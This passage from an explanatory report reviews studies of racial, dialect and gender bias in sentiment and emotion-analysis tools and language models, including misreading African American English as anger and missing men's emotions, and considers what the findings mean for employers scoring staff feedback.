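The corpus uses names to stand for race, but names also suggest social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected impressions of 1,000 full names from 11,530 people. On average, respondents assumed that people with typically Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with typically white names. When the researchers stated the person's degree, respondents still placed Black names in a lower social class, though the gap was much smaller when the degree was from an Ivy League university.

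Software trained on human writing may have learned the same associations, so a lower score for "Tanisha" than for "Katie" could reflect class as well as race. The result is the same either way for an employee called Tanisha, but the distinction matters when someone applies the finding to Black employees in general, most of whom do not have such names. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, reports that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012 received a first name more common among Black mothers than white ones.

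Some names in the corpus are also weak signals of race. In the same birth records, 84% of children named Latoya had Black mothers, but only 61% of those named Leroy did. The corpus lists Jasmine as a Black name, but most children named Jasmine did not have Black mothers.

The rarity of a name could also contribute to race gaps, because modern language models break uncommon words into pieces, and white men's names are the most likely to stay whole. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) separated race from the number of pieces by comparing names of different races that BERT splits into the same number of pieces. They used multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which wrong answers the model chose for each name. Race had a clear effect even among names with the same number of pieces, and the number of pieces also had an effect among names of the same race. The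 experiment did not involve sentiment scores, but its results make it less likely that rarity alone explains race gaps.

### Newer models

Câmara and colleagues also ran the original corpus through three models of the BERT type, which they had trained to score the four emotions. They fitted an equation that separates race, gender and the combination of the two:

score = β₀ + β₁ × Black + β₂ × woman + β₃ × Black × woman

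The variables "Black" and "woman" equal 1 if the description fits the person in the sentence and 0 if not. A negative β₃ means Black women score lower than the separate effects of race and gender would predict.

The results only partly match the 2018 pattern. Two of the three models scored sentences with Black names significantly lower on joy, as most of the 2018 submissions had. But all three also scored them lower on fear and sadness, whereas most of the 2018 submissions had scored them higher. The largest race coefficient was −0.052, for joy in BERT. If it is on the log-odds scale, as is usual in this type of regression, it would lower a score of 0.50 to about 0.49.

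The researchers looked for the stereotype of the angry Black woman, but β₃, the effect of the combination of race and gender, was negative for anger in all three models. In the multilingual version of BERT, Black women still scored slightly higher for anger than white men, because the separate effects of race and gender (0.014 and 0.018) outweighed the combined effect of −0.015.

Câmara and colleagues made four more versions of the corpus, with Latino and Arab names and in Spanish and Arabic. The English BERT model scored sentences with Arab names higher on all four emotions, including joy. Such a model could make a team with many Arab names look more emotional without making it look more negative.

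Chatbot-style language models don't need training on labelled tweets, so a tester can ask them directly for a score. Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, gave four small models the 8,640 sentences and asked each model to rate the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 100. The table shows the average rating for Black names minus the average for white names on three of the emotions.

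| | TinyLlama | Phi-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −4.3 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Fear | +1.3 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| Sadness | −1.7 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −3.5 |

The gaps differ in direction between models, and most are under 2 points out of 100. The largest is TinyLlama's, at 4.3 points, of which 3.6 come from sentences with the word "displeasing", which it rated at 44 for Black names and 80 for white names. Kumar and colleagues generated the models' answers with some randomness and compared plain averages without a significance test, so some of these gaps may be noise. On gender, they conclude that all four models rated women's emotions as slightly more intense, but their figures for TinyLlama show higher anger and fear for men.

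These models were small even in 2025. Recent name-swapping tests on other tasks have found little effect in somewhat larger models. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), four open models rated the severity of a patient's pain in six cases, with 16 different names. One model gave every name the same average, 7.33, and in each of the others the highest and lowest averages differed by at most 0.24. Black names did not consistently get lower ratings. A name may have less influence in a longer case description than in a five-word sentence.

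A small gap on a public test can also mean that developers trained the model to pass it, and the Equity Evaluation Corpus has been public since 2018. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) includes a check for this in a study of geographic bias. GPT-6 Luna had rated different places almost identically on qualities such as their residents' intelligence. The ratings stayed close together after the question was reworded, which is evidence against training on the exact wording. But reversing the rating scale raised the share of refusals on intelligence from 10% to 61% when the places appeared as coordinates, a change that a bias test would miss if it counted only the answers.

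One way to avoid fixed templates is to have a language model write the test sentences. In *BTC-SAM* (2025), the model receives a social group and a concept and writes sentences that connect them. Given a second instruction, it rewrites each sentence for another group. One sentence praises a leader for being ahead in decision-making, and the rewrite changes "his followers" to "her followers". This is much closer to a performance review than the template sentence "I saw Josh in the market". The tester has to check that nothing else in the sentence has changed, since any other difference could also change the score.

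### A version for non-native English

All these tests look for bias based on the person a sentence mentions. In 2019, Zhiltsova, Caton and Mulwa, in *Mitigation of Unintended Biases against Non-Native English Texts in Sentiment Analysis*, adapted the corpus to look for bias based on who wrote the text. They relied on the known tendency of people writing in a second language to prefer words that resemble words in their first. For example, a French speaker is more likely to write "fatigue" and a German speaker "weariness".

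The researchers paired such words with common synonyms and put each word into the template "Talking about … made me feel …", filling the second blank with one of the corpus's 40 emotion words. The 292 pairs for French, 32 for Spanish and 45 for Italian produced 29,520 sentences, which the researchers scored with four lexicon-based programs, including VADER and TextBlob.

For French, all four programs gave the two sets of sentences significantly different scores on anger, fear and sadness. The number of word pairs affected ranged from 19 in TextBlob's sentiment score to 133 in SentimentR. For Spanish, only SentimentR and Afinn showed a significant difference. Zhiltsova and colleagues then edited the lexicons to give both words in each pair the same value, which removed the significant differences on the three negative emotions.

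The test covers only one habit of non-native writers and contains no text by them. The researchers searched nearly 90,000 Reddit posts by French speakers to find French-like words in real use, but they did not compare the posts' scores with what the writers felt. Some synonyms may also differ slightly in meaning, in which case a different score would be correct. No program showed a gap for Italian, because none of the paired words was in any of the four lexicons.

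## African American English read as anger

Tests for bias by author need text by the people concerned, and for African American English (AAE) researchers have mostly used tweets.

AAE has grammatical patterns that standard American English lacks. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) gives several examples. In "They be waking up too early", the unchanging "be" means this happens regularly. In "I told him you done changed", "done" marks the change as complete. Speakers can also leave out "is", as in "She tall". None of these patterns expresses a feeling. Not all Black Americans use AAE and, as *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) notes, not everyone who uses it is Black, so a test of dialect is not exactly a test of race.

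Outsiders can also easily misread some habits of expression. Dorn and colleagues give the example of "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but is often banter among Black speakers. A speaker may also liven up "Get out of bed" to "Get your lazy behind out of bed" without being any angrier.

### The Los Angeles tweets

Dorn and colleagues started with 5.8 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014. They dropped very short tweets and those with links, which left 2.7 million. A program searched each tweet for 15 features of AAE, such as "ain't", the habitual "be" and certain slang words. It scored each feature from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores to get a dialect density score. Dialect density was higher in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, with a correlation (r) of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

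The researchers treated a score of 0.07 or more as high. One feature at full strength adds 1/15, or about 0.067, so a tweet could reach the threshold with one clear feature and weak evidence of another. "AAE tweets" below means tweets that scored 0.07 or more.

The three AAE-speaking Black annotators and nine people who don't speak the dialect labelled 875 of the tweets for seven emotions. About half of these tweets were in AAE, and for those the researchers counted only the three AAE speakers' labels. They then compared the labels with the output of seven programs. Three of these (a lexicon, Llama-3.1 and a small DeepSeek model) matched the annotators' labels so poorly that the researchers left them out of the comparison of error rates.

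SpanEmo, a BERT-based classifier popular with researchers, detected anger in 25% of the standard English tweets that contained none, and in 60% of such tweets in African American English (AAE). GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, had a lower overall false positive rate of 12%, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on AAE tweets as on standard English tweets. These figures imply rates of roughly 7% for standard English and 20% for AAE.

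The programs also missed joy more often in AAE tweets than in standard English tweets. GPT-4o-mini missed it four times as often, though its rates were low, at roughly 15% and 4%. SpanEmo missed it 1.8 times as often.

Overall accuracy figures did not show these differences. On average across the emotions, SpanEmo found 82% of the cases annotators had marked in the full sample and 79% in the AAE tweets. On average, 33% of its labels were correct in the full sample and 35% in the AAE tweets. An employer who asked a vendor only for average accuracy on AAE would have seen almost no problem.

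### How firm the error rates are

SpanEmo's rates depend on a very low cut-off. The classifier scores how likely each emotion is to be present, and the researchers counted any emotion that scored at least 0.05. As a result, SpanEmo found 91% of the angry tweets, but about half of the tweets it marked as angry were not angry. A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false alarms for both dialects, but the study doesn't show whether the gap would shrink in proportion. The cut-off can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4o-mini gave labels directly and had a larger ratio.

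Each AAE tweet had only one or two annotators (24% had one), whereas the standard English tweets had an average of 3.4. Three other AAE speakers might have labelled the AAE tweets differently. However, these three agreed fairly well on anger (a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 among the outside annotators). They also marked more anger than the outside annotators did, so relying on their labels should, if anything, have made it harder to find excess anger in the software's output.

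Different instructions changed the language models' overall accuracy by about one percentage point at most. The researchers tried a plain instruction, one with three labelled examples, and one that also explained each example step by step. The explained examples were tweets that outsiders had misunderstood, and AAE-speaking members of the team wrote the explanations. Overall accuracy is an average over both dialects and all emotions, so the gap between the dialects could still have changed slightly.

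Latimer, a version of GPT whose developers trained it further on oral histories, folk tales and community publications, did slightly better. Its false positive rate for anger was 2.6 times as high on AAE tweets, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini, and it missed joy 3.5 times as often, compared with four times for GPT-4o-mini.

### Anger by neighbourhood

Dorn and colleagues also ran several programs on all 2.7 million tweets and compared the results by neighbourhood. They left out GPT-4o-mini and Latimer, which were too expensive to run on more than 2,500 tweets. Predicted anger had a median correlation of 0.27 with the share of Black residents and −0.51 with the share of white residents. Predicted joy fell slightly as the Black share rose (r = −0.10) and increased with the white share (r = 0.27).

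A correlation of 0.27 means that the Black share of the population accounts for about 7% of the variation in predicted anger between neighbourhoods. Some of the predicted difference may be real, as with the angrier group of employees in the first section's table, because neighbourhoods differ in income, policing and much else, and nobody knows how angry the residents were. The errors on the 875 labelled tweets make it likely that some of the difference is prediction error.

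### Where the error could come from

One explanation is that annotators who don't know the dialect treat swearing as a sign of anger, and classifiers trained on their labels learn to do the same. To test the first part, Dorn and colleagues fitted a linear equation for each annotator and each program, with a weight for each AAE feature in the dialect score. They averaged the sizes of the statistically significant weights across emotions. For a reclaimed slur, the average was 0.17 for the AAE speakers, 0.29 for the outside annotators and 0.20 for the programs. For "ass" used as a pronoun or for emphasis, the averages were 0.17, 0.21 and 0.24. The outside annotators and the programs both gave these words more weight than the AAE speakers did, though some of the differences are small.

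The equations also show that profanity is only part of the explanation. Dialect features of all kinds accounted for 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels and 26% in the outside annotators' labels, compared with 20% in the AAE speakers'. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was only 17%, although that model had the largest ratio of false anger between the dialects.

The AAE speakers marked more of every emotion except disgust in the AAE tweets than the outside annotators did, so the outsiders did not see too much anger overall. The outsiders may instead have seen anger in the wrong tweets because they reacted to the words while the AAE speakers judged the message. The labels from the four better programs tended to match the outsiders' labels more closely than the AAE speakers', as expected if the programs had been trained on labels from outsiders. But Dorn and colleagues did not train any program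 on the two sets of labels to see whether the error carried over.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews more direct evidence from research on offensive language. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that tweets with features of AAE tended to be labelled toxic in widely used training datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets repeated the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call the same tweets offensive, so at least part of the problem was in how people read them.

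Labels also vary with annotators' attitudes. Sap and colleagues (2022) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Toxicity is different from anger, but an annotator who mistakes friendly swearing for abuse could easily mistake it for anger too.

Resende and colleagues took AAE expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech and found that Flair scored them lower in YouTube film reviews as well as in the interviews. They got much the same results when they repeated their experiments without the sentences containing swear words, which is further evidence that profanity isn't the only cause.

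They also looked for pairs of sentences that had similar meanings but received scores at opposite extremes. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more AAE expressions in 77% of the 243 pairs and fewer in 12%. The gap was much smaller in the film reviews, where the worse-scoring sentence had more in 48% of the 568 pairs and fewer in 37%. These counts combine results from the sentiment tools and the toxicity tools, which were more biased.

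Another weakness of the interview result is that the white interviewees, from Ohio, used the dictionary's expressions about as often as the Black interviewees did, roughly one per sentence. Many entries are probably ordinary words that have an extra meaning in AAE. A high count in these interviews is therefore weak evidence that a speaker was using the dialect.

A second explanation is that training data contains too little AAE of any kind. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. A model trained on so few examples has little chance to learn what cheerful or neutral messages in AAE look like. This scarcity could also affect later stages of training, when developers use a "reward model" to score a chatbot's answers and steer it towards those people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) finds that reward models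 are less accurate on AAE and suggests the shortage of AAE in their training data as a possible reason.

### What language models associate with the dialect

Language models can also attach stereotypes to a dialect. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using a method from the study of human listeners. They showed a model the same statement in AAE and in standard English, and measured how likely it was to describe the speaker with various adjectives. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, use a version of this measure:

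q = score(adjective | AAE) − score(adjective | standard English)

Each score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the adjective, adjusted for the adjective's length. If q is positive for "lazy", the model assigns that word a higher probability after the AAE version.

According to Abdullah and Orji, most of the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested associated AAE with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The same models' associations were more favourable when the text named the speaker's race. Larger models were no less biased against the dialect. Training on human feedback, which developers use partly to stop models producing racist text, widened the gap between the models' associations with the dialect and those with the named race. A model can therefore do well on a test that uses Black and white names,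 such as the 2018 test of sentiment systems, and still be biased against AAE speakers.

Part of the penalty may reflect the low prestige of the dialect as well as the race of its speakers. Abdullah and Orji had ten models judge the speakers of 260 statements in AAE, standard American English, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in Nigerian schools and offices, did better than standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became closer. If the models had reacted only to the speakers' race or nationality, the two Nigerian varieties should have been rated similarly. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and they may not match what Nigerians would write,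 even though two native speakers checked them.

These experiments measure associations with a speaker, but an employer's tool would more often rate the message. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested message ratings with 2,019 AAE tweets, each paired with a standard English version of the same meaning written by a paid online worker. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B rated both versions from 1 to 5 on traits such as aggression, rudeness and calmness. All three models rated the AAE versions as more aggressive, ruder and less calm.

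When the models rated one tweet at a time, most of the differences were small to moderate. Kondapally and colleagues measured them with Cohen's d, the average gap between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. When the models saw both versions together, most of the differences grew, and DeepSeek-V3's average d increased by 52%. This matters for an employer who pastes a batch of comments into a chatbot and asks which are the most hostile, because the model then compares the comments with one another.

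Naming the dialect had helped Sap's annotators, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini showed larger gaps when they compared the two versions with the dialects labelled than without the labels.

### Tests on newer models

Most of the models discussed so far are small or old. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the broadest test of more recent ones. It tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and March 2026. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in standard English and made an AAE version of each by changing only the grammar and a few forms, such as "gon'" for "going to". The models then classified each message as expressing anger or not.

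All 19 models detected anger more often in the AAE versions, by an average of 15 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for nine of them. Eighteen models also rated the AAE versions as toxic more often, by an average of 9 points. Because the two versions had the same content, added swearing cannot explain these gaps.

All 20 messages expressed confrontation or frustration, so the test shows that models attribute more anger to tense messages when they are written in AAE. It doesn't show whether models mistake friendly or neutral messages for angry ones, which was the error with the Los Angeles tweets. Törnberg also gave the models ten messages at a time in a mix of both dialects, and Kondapally and colleagues' results suggest that this could have widened the gaps.

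The gaps were much larger when Törnberg tested for professionalism, using 15 short self-introductions. The models were 77 percentage points less likely to label the AAE versions professional in tone. Llama 4 Maverick labelled 94% of the standard versions professional and none of the AAE ones. Many human readers would also call AAE unprofessional, because employers have long treated standard English as the professional norm. A tool that scores "tone" could therefore penalise the dialect more heavily than one that scores anger.

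Törnberg found that the models were 3 percentage points more likely to call a person hireable if they had a Black name instead of a white one, but 31 points less likely if their introduction was in AAE. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check for.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested sentiment labels on a larger and more natural set of texts. It used a language model to translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English. Six open models then labelled each version positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed for 15% of the pairs with Gemma 3, the most consistent model, and for 53% with Llama-3.1-70B.

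Some of those differences could come from the translation or from a model's general inconsistency. To check, the researchers had the standard versions translated back into AAE and kept only the tweets for which a model gave both AAE versions the same label. The standard version still received a different label in 13% to 48% of cases, so dialect seems to affect the result. These figures include disagreements in either direction, so they don't show that the AAE versions were labeled more negative.

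### From tweets to writing at work

None of these studies used employee feedback. Many AAE speakers shift towards standard English at work, a practice known as code-switching. Their survey comments probably contain fewer AAE features and less swearing than the Los Angeles tweets, so the gap in error rates would probably be smaller.

If a fifth of a team's calm comments were in AAE as dense as in those tweets, and SpanEmo made errors at the same rates, it would mark 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 60% = 32% of the team's calm comments as angry, compared with 25% for a team that wrote only in standard English. With GPT-4o-mini's approximate rates, the figures would be about 10% and 7%. The team's average rises only modestly because most of the comments are in standard English, but employees who write in AAE would still have their calm comments marked as angry at the full AAE rate, which is 60% for SpanEmo.

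The gap is likely to be wider in workplace chat than in surveys. Chat messages are short and informal, and colleagues who know each other joke and tease. Chat would therefore contain more of the dialect and more of the banter that outsiders mistake for hostility.

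## Emotions written by men are missed more often

The tests on dialect relied mostly on labels from outside readers. For gender, a much larger collection of texts labelled by the writers themselves comes from TalkLife, where users attach a mood tag to each post to tell others how they feel. Smirnov and colleagues tested sentiment software on 1.7 million of these posts and found that it made more errors on texts by men than on texts by women.

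### Two opposite predictions

Earlier research gave reasons to expect more errors in either men's or women's texts. Software often works less well on women's data, probably because women are underrepresented in its training data. In media datasets, for example, men are cited three times as often as women. Annotators may also hold stereotypes about how women write, or most annotators may be men who read women's texts by their own norms. If so, errors should be more common in women's texts.

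Women tend to express emotion more openly than men, especially positive emotion, and men report more difficulty describing their feelings to others. Software can only score what the writer puts into words, so it should make more errors on men's texts.

Smirnov and colleagues registered their design and significance thresholds in advance, which kept them from choosing whichever tests gave the most striking answer.

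### The TalkLife test

The posts date from August 2011 to January 2019. The researchers selected 16 of the platform's 64 mood tags and sorted them into three negative emotions (sadness, anger and fear) and two positive ones (affection and happiness). They removed very short and very long posts, as well as posts by users who had not given their gender as male or female, which left 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 people.

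The registered test covered nine programs. Three use lexicons: VADER, the NRC emotion lexicon and LIWC, a word-counting program. The other six are trained classifiers. The researchers also ran nine language models that were not in the registered plan, and they treat those results as exploratory.

The programs use different labels, so the researchers converted every output to positive, negative or neutral. Detecting sadness in a post tagged "Furious" therefore counted as correct, since both are negative.

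They measured two kinds of error. A valence error is a label in the wrong direction, such as "positive" for a post tagged "Lonely". A salience error is a neutral label on a post whose writer reported a feeling. If a program labels C posts correctly, W in the wrong direction and N as neutral, then

valence error = W / (W + C)

salience error = N / (N + C)

If a program splits a set of negative posts evenly between the three labels, both errors are 50%, even though it has mislabelled two-thirds of the posts.

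The table shows the results for valence errors. Each pair combines one of the nine programs with one sentiment, emotion or mood tag.

| Level of analysis | Pairs tested | Significantly more errors for men | Significantly more errors for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| Sixteen mood tags | 144 | 115 | 0 |

Salience errors were also more common on men's posts, and by a wider margin. Two of the classifiers cannot make this error because they never return a neutral label. The NRC lexicon seemed to miss more of the women's negative posts, but the difference did not reach the registered threshold. All nine language models made both kinds of error more often on men's posts.

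The programs made more errors on men's posts than on women's, whether the posts were happy or unhappy. A simple bias towards positive labels for women cannot explain this, because it would cause fewer errors on women's happy posts but more on their unhappy ones.

The counts in the table make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. With 1.7 million posts, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The significance test also treats every post as independent, although the average user wrote almost 12. And because all the programs scored the same posts, anything unusual about the men on TalkLife would have affected every program.

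### Earlier evidence from hotel reviews

Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in sentiment analysis*, had already found the same pattern in a different kind of text, TripAdvisor reviews of hotels and restaurants by UK residents. A lexicon-based program was worse at detecting men's opinions than women's, which Thelwall attributed to men stating them less explicitly. Thelwall found no evidence that a separate version for each gender would solve the problem.

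Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, then tested classifiers trained on the reviews themselves. Each reviewer had rated the hotel or restaurant on a five-point scale, and the classifier had to predict that rating from the text, so the target came from the writer, as it did on TalkLife. Thelwall used equal numbers of reviews by men and women at each rating, so differences in their satisfaction could not affect the comparison.

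For classifiers trained on 4,000 reviews of three-star hotels, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.775 to 0.78 for women's reviews and 0.745 to 0.76 for men's. These ranges cover training on men's reviews, women's reviews and a mixture, so even classifiers trained only on men's reviews were more accurate on women's. The same was true of other hotels and restaurants, with one slight exception when the training set was largest.

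The gap is small. A correlation of 0.78 accounts for about 61% of the variation in ratings, and one of 0.76 for about 58%. Thelwall inferred gender from first names, so any mistakes would have mixed some men's reviews with the women's and made the gap look smaller.

### How large a false difference can become

The formula that Smirnov and colleagues use for the false excess of feeling among women, when a program misses a share e of their feelings and a share e + Δ of men's, is

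k = (1 − e) / (1 − (e + Δ)) − 1

With e = 0.20 and Δ = 0.05, k is 0.80 / 0.75 − 1, or 6.7%.

The same five-point difference matters more in a less accurate program. If the program misses 60% of women's feelings and 65% of men's, k is 0.40 / 0.35 − 1, or 14.3%. An employer therefore needs both error rates, not just the difference between them, to judge the effect.

On the TalkLife posts, k exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of program and mood tag, and reached about 50% in the worst combination. For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues cite research in which anxiety on social media rose by 20% after the election of a prime minister in Spain. A change in the proportion of men and women posting could produce a difference of that size in some programs' results without any change in mood.

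The size of the false excess depends heavily on the feeling, as the averages across all the programs show.

| Emotion | Average false excess among women, by mood tag |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Excited 23.7%, Happy 9.7% |
| Affection | Supportive 13.8%, Caring 13.3%, Loving 7.4% |
| Sadness | Lonely 15.5%, Sad 8.6% |
| Fear | Anxious 12.4%, Nervous 12.1%, Worried 11.7%, Afraid 9.1%, Stressed 8.5% |
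| Anger | Furious 16.6%, Angry 5.3%, Frustrated 4.1%, Annoyed 3.8% |

Annoyance and frustration, probably the most common complaints in employee surveys, have the smallest values. Excitement has the largest, so an employer who uses such software to measure enthusiasm for a new policy could underestimate it among men.

### Where the errors could come from

Because so many different programs had the same bias, Smirnov and colleagues suspected that it came from the human labels developers use to train them. Those labels may also be a source of the errors on African American English (AAE).

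To check whether people misread men, they used enISEAR, the dataset of short written accounts mentioned earlier. For *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019) had asked people in the UK and Ireland to describe an event that made them feel a given emotion, by completing a sentence such as "I felt joy when …". Troiano and colleagues then removed the emotion word and had five readers choose, from a list of seven, the emotion the writer had most likely felt. Men wrote 423 of the descriptions and women 578.

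Readers' labels were wrong 27.8% of the time for descriptions written by men and 23.6% of the time for those written by women. This gap is highly significant (p = 0.001) if each label counts separately, but the five labels for one description are not independent. When Smirnov and colleagues used the majority choice for each description, the error rates were 23.4% and 18.2%, and the p-value rose to 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

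The mix of emotions that men and women described doesn't explain the difference. Readers recognised joy 99% of the time and shame only 47% of the time, but men wrote a slightly smaller share of the shame descriptions than of the whole set. If readers had recognised each emotion equally often in men's and women's descriptions, their error rates would have been about 25% for men's and 26% for women's.

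However, the readers had a different task from the programs. Troiano and colleagues found that many of the readers' errors were confusions between two negative emotions. Readers took 35% of the shame descriptions for guilt, for example, and 25% of the disgust descriptions for anger. Those answers would have counted as correct in the TalkLife test. The readers also had no neutral option, so the experiment can't show whether people overlook men's feelings altogether.

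How annotators read men's texts can't fully explain the bias, because it also appears in programs that weren't trained on those readings. *LEIA* (2023) presents a classifier trained on more than 6 million posts whose writers labeled their own emotions. It was one of the nine programs in the registered test, and it too made more valence errors on men's posts. Thelwall's classifiers were trained on the reviewers' own ratings. The raters for VADER and the NRC lexicon scored single words, not posts by men or women.

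Thelwall's explanation, that men express their feelings less explicitly, fits all of these cases. A lexicon can't count an emotion word that the writer left out, and a classifier or human reader has less evidence without it. Li and colleagues found that outside readers and language models matched the writers' own labels most closely when posts were explicit, for example when a joyful post contained "happy" or a grateful one "thank you". They did not compare men with women on this point.

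The mood tags could also contribute. A TalkLife user who tags a post "Lonely" has already told readers how they feel and may not repeat it in the text. If men rely on the tag more than women do, a program that analyzes only the text will miss more of their feelings. Men might also choose tags more carelessly or ironically than women, in which case some of the program's apparent errors would be due to wrong tags. Smirnov and colleagues did not test these possibilities and leave the mechanism for later research.

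### What this means for women's scores

Unlike the tests with matched sentences, the TalkLife results concern what women write, and they don't support a general claim that women's texts get lower scores. When software misses a feeling, the score moves towards neutral, which raises it for a complaint and lowers it for praise. Since the software misses more of men's feelings, men's scores end up closer to neutral than women's for both complaints and praise.

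Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men each write one comment about a reorganisation. In both groups, 600 comments are negative, 200 positive and 200 neutral. The software wrongly marks 20% of the women's positive and negative comments as neutral, and 25% of the men's. It therefore finds 480 negative and 160 positive comments from the women, compared with 450 and 150 from the men. If the employer subtracts the negative share from the positive share, the women score −32 points and the men −30, so the women look unhappier. If the reorganisation is popular and the figures for positive and negative comments are reversed, the women score +32 and the men +30, so the same bias makes the women look happier.

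Valence errors add to this effect, because marking a complaint as praise moves the average twice as far as marking it as neutral.

*Investigating gender and racial-ethnic biases in sentiment analysis of language* (Zhou and Srivastava, 2024) found that lexicon-based tools gave women more varied scores than men in interviews from a team competition. This would fit the pattern of tools missing men's emotions more often, although the women may really have expressed more varied emotions.

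Missing an emotion can directly harm the person who expressed it. If an employer uses sentiment scores to decide which comments a manager reads, a man's complaint is more likely to go unread than a woman's. Smirnov and colleagues are most concerned about mental health and well-being support, where a missed sign of distress could mean nobody offers help.

Programs may also wrongly find emotion in women's writing more often, but this test could not detect that. Every post in it was tagged with an emotion, so there were no neutral posts to mislabel. Software that more readily labels women's writing as emotional would miss fewer of their emotions but also raise more false alarms. That tendency could explain part of the difference in salience errors, but it is less likely to explain the difference in valence errors, since that measure leaves out neutral labels.

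### How far the results apply to employees

Men and women may both be more guarded in an employer's survey than on TalkLife, which could narrow the gap between them. But guarded writing also raises the overall share of feelings that software misses, and under the formula, the same difference in error rates then has a larger effect. The difference in accuracy was small in the hotel reviews, which are closer in tone to survey comments than TalkLife posts are.

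The analysis covers only English. It includes only men and women, because too few users had chosen another gender option for a reliable comparison. It also doesn't divide them by race, so it can't show whether the software misses more of Black men's emotions than white men's.

To protect users' privacy, Smirnov and colleagues ran all the language models on their own computers, which limited them to models with 8 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also used only one instruction, with no examples. Larger commercial models might pick up more of what men leave unstated, but the study did not test this.

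## Language models told a person's race or gender

Smirnov and colleagues gave their language models an instruction and the text of a post. An employer can give a model much more, including facts about the writer. The model receives the instruction, any background information and the comment as one string of text, and it calculates which word is most likely to come next. If that word is a label such as "angry", everything earlier in the string can affect its probability, including a name or a line from a personnel file.

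Race or gender can enter a model's input in three ways. The comment may contain a name or a pronoun. The employer may add details from the employee's record, such as "female, 52, Black, night shift". Or the employer may instruct the model to answer as a certain kind of person, perhaps to predict how staff will react to a new policy without running a survey.

A result for one way of telling a model a person's race or gender doesn't carry over to the others. For example, instructing a model to answer as a woman invites it to use gender, unlike including the word "she" in a review.

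### Answering as a man or a woman

The best-known experiment on gender and emotion in language models is *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 7,586 descriptions of events from ISEAR, a collection in which about 3,000 people from 37 countries described times when they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. One is "When I had a serious argument with a dear person". The researchers told each model to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion that man or woman would feel during the event. They used three wordings of the instruction and five models: GPT-4, Mistral-7b and three sizes of Llama 2. They removed answers of more than one word, which left about 213,000.

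| Emotion | Answers as a man | Answers as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

All five models followed the same general pattern. The largest Llama 2 model had one of the widest gaps, answering "anger" 3,270 times in the role of a man and 645 times in the role of a woman. Mistral-7b had the smallest differences overall. However, in 53% of the cases where a model answered "anger" as a man, it also answered "anger" as a woman.

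The pattern might be accurate if men and women react differently to such events. To check, the researchers had the middle-sized Llama 2 model choose from ISEAR's seven emotions, and compared its choices with the emotions the writers had reported. When answering as a woman, the model missed 51% of the reported anger, compared with 7% when answering as a man. As a man, it overused the label, and 49% of its "anger" answers were wrong, compared with 19% as a woman. By contrast, its "sadness" answers were wrong more often as a woman (54%) than as a man (15%).

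These errors support the researchers' conclusion that the model relied on stereotypes, but the instructions encouraged it to do so. One instruction was to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". ISEAR also can't show how often men and women get angry, because its creators asked people about all seven emotions. And the models date from 2023.

### Reading a situation from a group's viewpoint

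In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Okawa, Zhao and colleagues asked how a member of a group would read a situation, a task closer to what an annotator does. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words without using the word. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, then completed a sentence such as "As a Black woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is".

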